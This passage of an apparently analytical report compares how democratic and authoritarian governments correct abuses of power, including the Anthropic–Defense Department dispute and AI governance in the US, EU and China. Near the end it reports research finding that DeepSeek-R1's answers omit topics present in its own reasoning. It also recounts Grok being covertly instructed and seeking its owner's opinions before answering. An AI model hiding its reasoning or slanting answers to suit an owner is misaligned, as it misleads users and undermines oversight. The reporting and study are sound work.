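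The studies also don't compare similar police AI in democracies and autocracies. *AI-tocracy* covers only China, and nobody has repeated it in a democracy to see whether police there also buy facial recognition after protests and whether fewer people then protest. The export data suggest that strong democracies behave differently, but the data cover only imports, and a rich democracy can buy from its own companies. We therefore have good evidence that AI can help an authoritarian government suppress dissent, but much less evidence on how far elections and courts would prevent a democratic one from doing the same.

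## How democracies have abused power and how they corrected it

American elections, courts and newspapers have not stopped the US government from sabotaging its critics or from helping a foreign army that was committing mass murder. Defenders of democracy usually accept this but reply that a democracy finds out about its wrongs and corrects them, whereas a dictatorship carries on until the ruler changes his mind or dies. One way to test this defence is to measure the time to correction, which runs from the start of a wrong until the government stops it or a court or legislature forbids it. The five democratic cases below all come from the United States, and other democracies may do better or worse.

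### The FBI's secret programmes

Between 1956 and 1971 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran secret programmes, called COINTELPRO, to disrupt domestic political groups. The programmes first targeted the Communist Party, and later the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists, black nationalists and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people dismissed from their jobs and stirred up violence between rival groups. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King recordings made in his hotel rooms, with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

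No statute authorised the FBI's COINTELPRO programme. The bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, approved it himself and told attorneys general little about it. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a report by Senate investigators, lists "maintaining the existing social and political order" among the programme's purposes. The committee's main domestic report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that the agencies had investigated many people whom nobody suspected of a crime.

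The public learned of COINTELPRO because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed the files to newspapers. Hoover closed the central programme within weeks, although, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, he kept the option of similar operations case by case. The Senate did not set up its inquiry until January 1975. The inquiry, as quoted by Alpha History, concluded that the agencies had used tactics "unworthy of a democracy and occasionally reminiscent of totalitarian regimes".

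The reforms were substantial. In 1976 the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, and the attorney general restricted domestic investigations, though his successors later loosened the restrictions. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required agencies to get warrants from a special court before wiretapping people inside the country to gather foreign intelligence. Redress for the victims was much more limited. A judge awarded the Socialist Workers Party $264,000 in 1986, thirty years after the programmes began. A jury convicted two senior FBI officials over illegal break-ins from the same period, but President Reagan pardoned them in 1981.

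### Phone records and Section 702

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records included the numbers and times of calls but not what people said. President Bush first authorised this on his own. From 2006 the FISA court approved it in secret, under a section of the Patriot Act that allowed the government to demand "relevant" business records. More than a dozen of the court's judges renewed the order. The court, which Congress had created to prevent a repeat of the earlier abuses, approved this new one for seven years after hearing only the government's side.

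Newspapers reported part of the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006, but the public had no proof until Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order in June 2013. Three months earlier, the director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. An official oversight board later found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled the collection illegal in May 2015, Congress banned it in June, and it stopped in November, 14 years after it had started. A narrower replacement still collected more than 500 million records in 2017, and the NSA abandoned it in 2019.

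The reform did not change a larger programme. Under Section 702 of FISA, which dates from 2008, the NSA collects the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The programme had nearly 270,000 foreign targets in 2023. The database also includes messages from Americans who write to those targets, and the FBI can search it for an American's name without a warrant. A court opinion released in 2023 described hundreds of thousands of improper searches, some of them for protesters and political donors.

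In April 2024, Congress tightened the FBI's internal rules for searching the Section 702 database for Americans' communications. An amendment requiring a warrant for these searches failed on a 212–212 tie in the House. A federal judge in New York later held that such searches generally need a warrant, but she let the conviction in that case stand. The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years, which forced Congress to take it up again in 2026. Congress has mostly debated the Americans in the database. Foreigners gained some protection in 2022, when President Biden let people from approved countries, mainly in Europe, bring complaints to a special review body.

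### Mass killing in Indonesia

In October 1965 the Indonesian army blamed the country's Communist Party for a failed coup. Over the following months soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people, most of them unarmed, and imprisoned hundreds of thousands more without trial. The United States supplied the army with communications equipment and gave money to a civilian group helping with the campaign. An American embassy official also gave the army the names of thousands of party members.

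The victims could not vote in the United States, and the Johnson administration made these decisions in secret, so American voters had no chance to object. Newspapers reported the killings at the time, but the public did not learn about the lists until the journalist Kathy Kadane revealed them in 1990, almost 25 years later. Embassy files released in 2017 show that diplomats reported the massacres in detail as they happened.

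The effect of American help is uncertain, because the army was already determined to destroy the party and the official who supplied the names said he had taken them from published sources. The United States has never corrected the abuse. No American official faced charges, and no American government has apologised or paid compensation. Indonesia's president expressed regret in 2023 for the killings and other abuses.

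### Merged data in immigration enforcement

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share data, officially to find waste and fraud. In April, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hired the software company Palantir for about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system to help officers choose whom to arrest and track who had left the country. That month the tax authority agreed to give ICE immigrants' addresses. ICE later submitted about 1.28 million names and received roughly 47,000 addresses. The health department also gave ICE records from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, which maps possible targets and scores how likely each address is to be correct.

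The administration says it is using lawful powers to find people who have no right to be in the country, and Palantir says its customers control their own data. Opponents object that people gave this information in order to pay taxes or see a doctor, and that fear of arrest will keep them from doing either.

This system somewhat resembles the police platform in Xinjiang, which also merged records and gave officers names to pursue. But Americans learned about it within weeks, partly from public contract notices, and they could sue. In November 2025 a federal judge suspended the sharing of tax data, relying on a confidentiality law that Congress passed in 1976 after President Nixon tried to use tax records against his enemies. The law passed in response to that earlier abuse let the judge correct this one quickly, which is an advantage of democracy that time to correction does not measure.

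Opponents had less success in the Medicaid case. A judge blocked the transfers for 20 states in August 2025 but ruled in December that ICE could have basic details such as addresses. Even a complete victory could not have undone every arrest or deportation that resulted from data already shared.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The latest case is a dispute over what the armed forces may do with AI, and people disagree about whether it involved an abuse of power. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern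 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Amodei told the defence department that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions that belong to the president and the American people. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that his spokesman said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

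Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the department, added that Anthropic had expected it to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. An army could reasonably refuse such terms, and the department was free to buy its AI elsewhere. It went much further than that:

- On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
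- On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".
- On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes.

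Anthropic won in California. Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary order in March and a final one on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had denied it a hearing and had gone beyond the statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its technical argument that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude after delivery.

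Anthropic lost in Washington, where the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even if the motive was good. It also found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

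Both rulings stand for now. The department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ban does not cover the whole government. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. A related appeal in California was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

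Both courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that objects to the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, but neither decided whether the armed forces may use AI in those ways. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so the company could win every remaining appeal without changing what the armed forces do. This casts doubt on Forethought's idea that contracts could restrain a government's use of AI, because they would do so only if every capable supplier insisted on similar terms or Congress wrote the terms into law.

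### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government moved China's peasants into huge communes and sent many of them to make steel instead of growing food. The state took grain based on local officials' false harvest reports, and exported about four million tonnes in 1959 while peasants starved. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared calculated in 2015 that the countryside had produced enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to more than 45 million, and many are near 30 million.

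The party's leadership, above all Mao, authorised all this. Mao had a good opportunity to change course in July 1959, when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticising the campaign. Instead, he dismissed Peng and had the party hunt for officials who agreed with the criticism. Requisitioning continued, and 1960 was the deadliest year.

The Chinese Communist Party changed course in November 1960. It let peasants farm small private plots again, and in 1961 it imported grain. The change came less than three years after the Great Leap Forward began and 16 months after Peng's letter. The American government took far longer to stop COINTELPRO or the collection of phone records. But the famine was killing around ten million people a year, so delay did far more harm than in any of the American cases, and comparing how quickly governments corrected their abuses means little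 without accounting for that difference.

The correction also changed little besides the policy. Mao kept his position and launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. During it, Red Guards beat Peng, who died in custody in 1974. Collective farming survived until Deng's reforms. The party admitted in 1981 that the Great Leap had caused serious losses, but gave no death toll. *Tombstone*, a history of the famine by the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng, is still banned in mainland China.

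### How quickly, how fully and for whom

| Case | Start to public exposure | Start to main correction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 15 years | 15 years to closure, 20 to 22 to new rules | Little compensation; later attorneys general loosened the rules |
| Phone records | 12 years for proof | 14 years | Section 702 |
| Indonesia | Almost 25 years for the lists | None | No American apology or compensation |
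| Immigration data | Weeks | 4 to 8 months, in part | ICE kept access to some data |
| Anthropic | Immediate | 1 month to a temporary order, 6 to a final one | The other designation |
| Great Leap Forward | Leaders warned after about 1 year; public admission after 23 | Under 3 years | Mao, the communes and censorship |

American abuses were checked much sooner when they were open than when they were secret. People won a court order within months against conduct they knew about, while secret abuses lasted 14 or 15 years and ended because burglars or a contractor broke the law to reveal them. The table probably understates American abuses, because it cannot include those that nobody has exposed. It probably understates China's for the same reason, and fewer people there are free to look for them.

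Elections played a surprisingly small part in correcting these abuses. No president lost office over COINTELPRO or the NSA's collection of phone records. Leakers, journalists, judges and congressional committees brought about most of the corrections, so the case for democracy depends more on free speech and independent courts than on voting. This makes the recent decline of American democracy more worrying. V-Dem's measures of elections have held steady, but its measure of how far Congress constrains the president has fallen by a third.

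Time to correction misses the wrongs that officials never attempt because they fear exposure, and nobody can count those. That fear can't be very strong, though, when the only two officials convicted in these cases received pardons. The clearest difference from China is in what happened to the critics. Peng lost his office and eventually his life. Anthropic says that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, but it was able to sue the government, win one of its two cases and keep criticising.

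Foreigners benefited least from these corrections. The 2015 reform protected Americans' phone records but left foreigners abroad open to surveillance. Even Anthropic's limit on surveillance covers only Americans, and its terms for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. Some corrections did partly protect foreigners. President Ford banned political assassination after the Church Committee exposed CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, and American judges protected some immigrants' data because they were inside the country. China has done no better by its foreign victims. It was the main foreign backer of the Khmer Rouge, who caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians in the 1970s, and it has never apologised. On this narrow point the American and Chinese governments look much alike, which fits the finding that democracies have treated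 enemy civilians no better in war than autocracies have.

### If AI leaves only a few years

Suppose AI development decides within three years who will hold power for a very long time. If a secret abuse took as long to become public as the older ones did, people would still not know about it when the three years ended. The new rules of 1976 to 1978 and 2015 were useful because the same institutions were still there to obey them, and that might no longer be true by the time new rules were written for AI.

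Exposure of abuses could also become rarer. COINTELPRO produced paper files that burglars could carry away, and the NSA needed thousands of employees and contractors with access to its secrets. A programme run mostly by AI systems might have only a handful of human witnesses. But AI could also help auditors and journalists search contracts and budgets for signs of hidden activity, if they had access to the records.

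Abuses disputed in public have a better chance of being corrected in time. A judge protected Anthropic within a month, and three years is long enough for a full trial and an appeal. But AI develops quickly even on that timescale. The lawsuits over the old contract had hardly begun when Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, less than six weeks after Trump's order. Several federal agencies soon wanted to use it.

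War slows correction further. In April the D.C. court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It did not want to manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges would probably be even more reluctant to intervene during a close race with China, when a government could say that almost any limit on its AI would help the enemy.

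Democratic correction would therefore help most if AI develops slowly and the abuse is visible. In a fast and secret transition, it could lose much of its advantage over authoritarian correction, and checks would have to operate before anyone had proof of wrongdoing. Expiry dates can already do this. Congress voted on the phone records programme in 2015 partly because the law behind it was about to lapse. If emergency AI powers expired every six months unless renewed, legislators would have to vote on them several times within three years, but those votes would achieve little if legislators knew no more about the AI programme than most of them knew about the phone records programme before Snowden.

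## Who controls AI on paper in the United States, Europe and China

A check can work before anyone has proof of wrongdoing only if a company's charter or a country's law already provides for it. American charters and laws leave most decisions about advanced AI to the companies that build it. The European Union (EU) gives more power to a regulator, and China gives even more to the state and the Communist Party above it.

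### Who can overrule an American chief executive

Nobody at Meta can overrule its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He owns only about 13 per cent of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. This gives him about 61 per cent of the votes, enough to choose the directors who supervise him. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, is much easier to replace. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes in its parent company and could remove him if they agreed.

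Elon Musk runs xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. SpaceX has since gone public in a listing that concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose against profit, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped this status in 2024.

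OpenAI has a stronger check on paper. A nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. Under an October 2025 agreement with two state attorneys general, the foundation's safety committee can also stop a model's release. But an earlier OpenAI board found such powers hard to use. When it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board.

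Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. A majority of them decides how to cast those votes, so any four can outvote all the public shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Those four directors could dismiss Amodei. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

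It is unclear how independent the trust would be in a serious dispute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from a stock exchange rule that would require an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Amodei's sister Daniela, on that committee. The founders' control could eventually end. If fewer than three of them remain for 90 days, their special share lapses after a further 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

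Money may restrict all these people more than any charter does. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and about $70 billion of that is due within a year. It has enough cash to cover the first year even if sales fall. It would have to grow rapidly to pay for the rest, so a long delay to its best models would be very expensive.

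### What happened to Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025 users discovered a line in its instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said an employee had added the line without asking, and the company removed it.

In May, when users asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects, Grok started bringing up the unsupported claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Musk had promoted. xAI admitted that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" telling Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company never named the person, but it began publishing Grok's instructions.

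In July, xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and said an update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok imitate the tone and opinions of users' posts, including extremist ones. The next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI admitted this, explained that the model had no opinion of its own and was looking for what the company or Musk might think, and changed the instructions again.

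xAI did not admit that Musk had ordered any of this. Better evidence of his influence comes from an exchange that The New York Times described that September. Grok had told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation driven by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. A new version the next day named low birth rates, which he had warned about for years.

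An owner, and apparently an employee, can therefore change overnight the answers that millions of people get from a model. But these changes were crude, and users noticed most of them within hours. Users would have had much more trouble finding a bias the company had introduced in training.

### What Washington can require

The US government has tried to influence models' politics through what it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for replacing its model.

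The order does not cover what companies sell to anyone other than the government, and the guidance that followed in December mainly calls for documents from suppliers and a way to report bad answers. The order could still have wider effects, because companies may not want to train a separate model for the government and the administration decides what counts as neutral.

No federal law gives officials a general power to stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining the most capable models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). In what Trump called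 "self-policing", the companies promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to hire an independent auditor and to have a board committee oversee both.

Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. One of its four leaders is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the defence department. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that nothing released at the time gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, which seems to have no legal force.

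At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, companies that signed the accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date. This is progress, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord has no penalty for ignoring the auditor's findings.

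### Binding laws in the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It also protects employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. As first passed, it would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor signed it only after lawmakers agreed to drop that ban. Illinois's law also requires safety audits.

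The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. Publicity may matter more than the fines, since journalists, investors and a company's own staff can hold it to a safety plan it has published.

Amodei, whose company supported all three laws, now considers transparency too weak. He wants the federal government to be able to block a model if independent tests find unacceptable risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or AI research that speeds up the other three. He would confine the power to those risks and add protections against political favouritism. These precautions are sensible because a president who could block any model for any reason could punish companies that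 displeased him.

In December 2025 Trump created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no authority to cancel these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress does have that authority but has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The leading proposal in the House, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but its Democratic sponsor now wants stricter state laws to survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI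 Rulebook*, 2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take about 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Any binding federal AI law before 2029 therefore needs either his consent or the votes of many Republicans.

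### The European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI for social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, and, except for medical or safety reasons, reading emotions at work or school. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first. European police could not legally use many of the methods that Chinese police used in Xinjiang.

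Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, test their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model poses a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Companies can challenge these decisions at the EU's Court of Justice.

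This is close to what Amodei wants for Washington, but it applies only to the European market. The Commission could keep an American model out of that market, but it would have no authority over how the developer or the American army used the model in the United States. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to stop a European government from misusing AI where misuse could be most dangerous.

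### China

The main Chinese rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, date from 2023. Anyone who offers such a service to the public must uphold "core socialist values", and the service must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. The rules also forbid discrimination and protect privacy. They do not apply to systems that companies develop or use without offering them to the public.

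A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies need at least 2,000 questions for testing their models, covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of core socialist values. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it gets in a test.

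A model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set of questions, some of them about China's political system and history, so to pass it must give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject altogether. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested companies' models themselves. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

Officials also have influence inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to let party members organise at work, although in private companies these groups do not usually run the business. The state can gain more say through "golden shares", small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund linked to the internet regulator took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors.

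In China, private owners still make most commercial decisions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a national project to build AGI would need. But owners depend on the Communist Party's tolerance. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Ten days later the authorities stopped the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, and in 2023 he gave up control of it.

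Chinese law restricts companies much more than it restricts the state. A 2021 privacy law applies to government agencies as well as companies, and companies can sue an agency that treats them unlawfully. But the privacy law lets agencies use personal data to carry out their legal duties, and a 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Judges cannot strike down either law. In 2017 the president of China's highest court told judges to resist judicial independence, which he called an erroneous Western idea.

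### Four powers compared

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | The company; officials have no general power | The company; the Commission, within the EU | The company; the regulator, for public services |
| Who can demand a model's use? | Possibly the president, under a wartime production law | National governments, if their own emergency laws allow it; not the Commission | The government, under intelligence and mobilisation laws |
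| Who can refuse the state? | Companies, which can decline contracts and sue | Companies, which can appeal to national and EU courts | Companies can sue agencies, but no court can overrule the party |
| Who can remove the decision-maker? | Founders, boards or a trust in companies; voters or Congress for the president | The European Parliament for the Commission, by a two-thirds vote; voters for national governments | In practice, the party leadership, for both companies and the state |

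China has more power than the United States to stop a dangerous model before the public can use it. This would be an advantage if careless companies were the main danger and Chinese officials checked models for dangerous abilities as carefully as they check for forbidden opinions.

The US government's legal power to demand the use of a company's AI model is uncertain. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders, but no court has decided whether he could use it to make a company retrain a model or remove its safeguards. The defence department threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, then chose a different punishment, which the company could challenge in court. A Chinese company challenging a similar demand from the Communist Party would have to rely on judges who answer to the Party.

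Xi Jinping is also much harder to remove than an American president. In 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. Xi's more important post, leader of the party, never had a term limit. The party's Central Committee could in theory replace him, but its members largely owe their careers to him.

The US government's influence over AI companies also extends beyond its formal powers. Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 during a national security scandal, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board had changed its mind six days later, after Trump and his vice-president pressed the directors. No law gave Trump a say in the decision. But the directors could have refused, and senators have promised to investigate, which nobody could do for Ant Group.

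In all three places, AI rules restrict companies much more than they restrict armies and intelligence services. Amodei proposes several American laws to change this. Under these laws, a court or legal panel could switch off autonomous weapons, and nobody could use fully autonomous weapons inside the country. The government could no longer buy Americans' data in bulk to avoid getting a warrant. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. These proposals would protect Americans far more than foreigners, as most earlier American reforms did.

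### Is private control accountable?

Voters did not choose Zuckerberg, Musk or the founders of Anthropic and cannot remove them. If one of their companies won the race to build advanced AI, it would be odd to call the result democratic control just because the company was based in a democracy. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, compares the danger to the East India Company, which came to act like a state.

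Companies also influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them. Transformer reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates. Several of Trump's AI officials had worked for, or invested in, companies affected by their decisions. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz used fear of an authoritarian winner to weaken democratic control at home, paying for a campaign that warned that a proposed Californian safety law would "let China take the lead on AI".

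Defenders of private control reply that several rival companies that must obey the law are very different from a single party that is above it. People who disliked what Musk did to Grok could use ChatGPT or Claude instead. The companies also oppose one another in politics. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia lobbied against them. Companies sometimes lose political fights too, as they did over the freeze on state laws. Chinese companies also compete fiercely, but they all need approval from the same regulator, and none of them can fund a campaign against the party.

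This is a good reply as long as several companies have comparable models and the government can make them obey the law. If one company got far ahead, only the law would constrain it, and in the United States the law cannot yet stop a release. Cooperation between companies could also weaken competition. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already sued over their alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Slowing down together might be much safer than racing, but an agreement among a few companies on the pace of AI development would give them a great deal of power over everyone else, unless elected legislators set its terms.

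## Tests of AI models built under each system

Chinese developers must make their public models uphold "core socialist values", while American developers mostly decide for themselves what their models say. Researchers have found that Chinese and American models often answer the same political questions differently, as we would expect if these rules matter. How much they differ depends on the subject and the language, and some American models are also reluctant to criticise dictators.

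### Refusals and wrong answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They asked in both Chinese and English, except with one Chinese model. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

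Pan and Xu also found that about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent of the American models'. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong about 8 per cent of the time, within the American models' range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons, though that may have been an ordinary error by a weak model.

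The refusals are harder to explain as incompetence, because the gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only one of the four Chinese models released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This suggests the rules may have caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and most of the others also date from 2023. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the link.

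### What DeepSeek leaves out

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara made this comparison for DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored.

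DeepSeek gave no answer on 12 topics. For the rest, the researchers counted how many of the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning and how many of those appeared in the answer. If the reasoning used four keywords and the answer used one of them, the score was 25 per cent. On 72 topics the score was zero, meaning that the model reasoned about the subject but used none of the keywords from its reasoning in the answer. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with the 20 uncensored topics that the researchers used for comparison.

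Those 20 topics had nothing to do with China, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek avoids sensitive subjects or all subjects related to China. But the model also answered normally about China's environment and technology, which suggests that it avoids sensitive subjects.

Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's. R1 had tended to leave out words about transparency, government accountability and people organising themselves. V3 may censor such words too, so this method may miss some of what R1 suppressed. The researchers did not test an American model, so we do not know how often one would leave parts of its own reasoning out of its answer.

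### CAISI's evaluations

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

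The political test had 190 questions, according to the security news site iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports one set of results in which DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 12 per cent of its answers in Chinese and 5 per cent of those in English, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The difference is real, but calling it fourfold overstates it, since most of V3.1's answers did not repeat the party's line even in Chinese.

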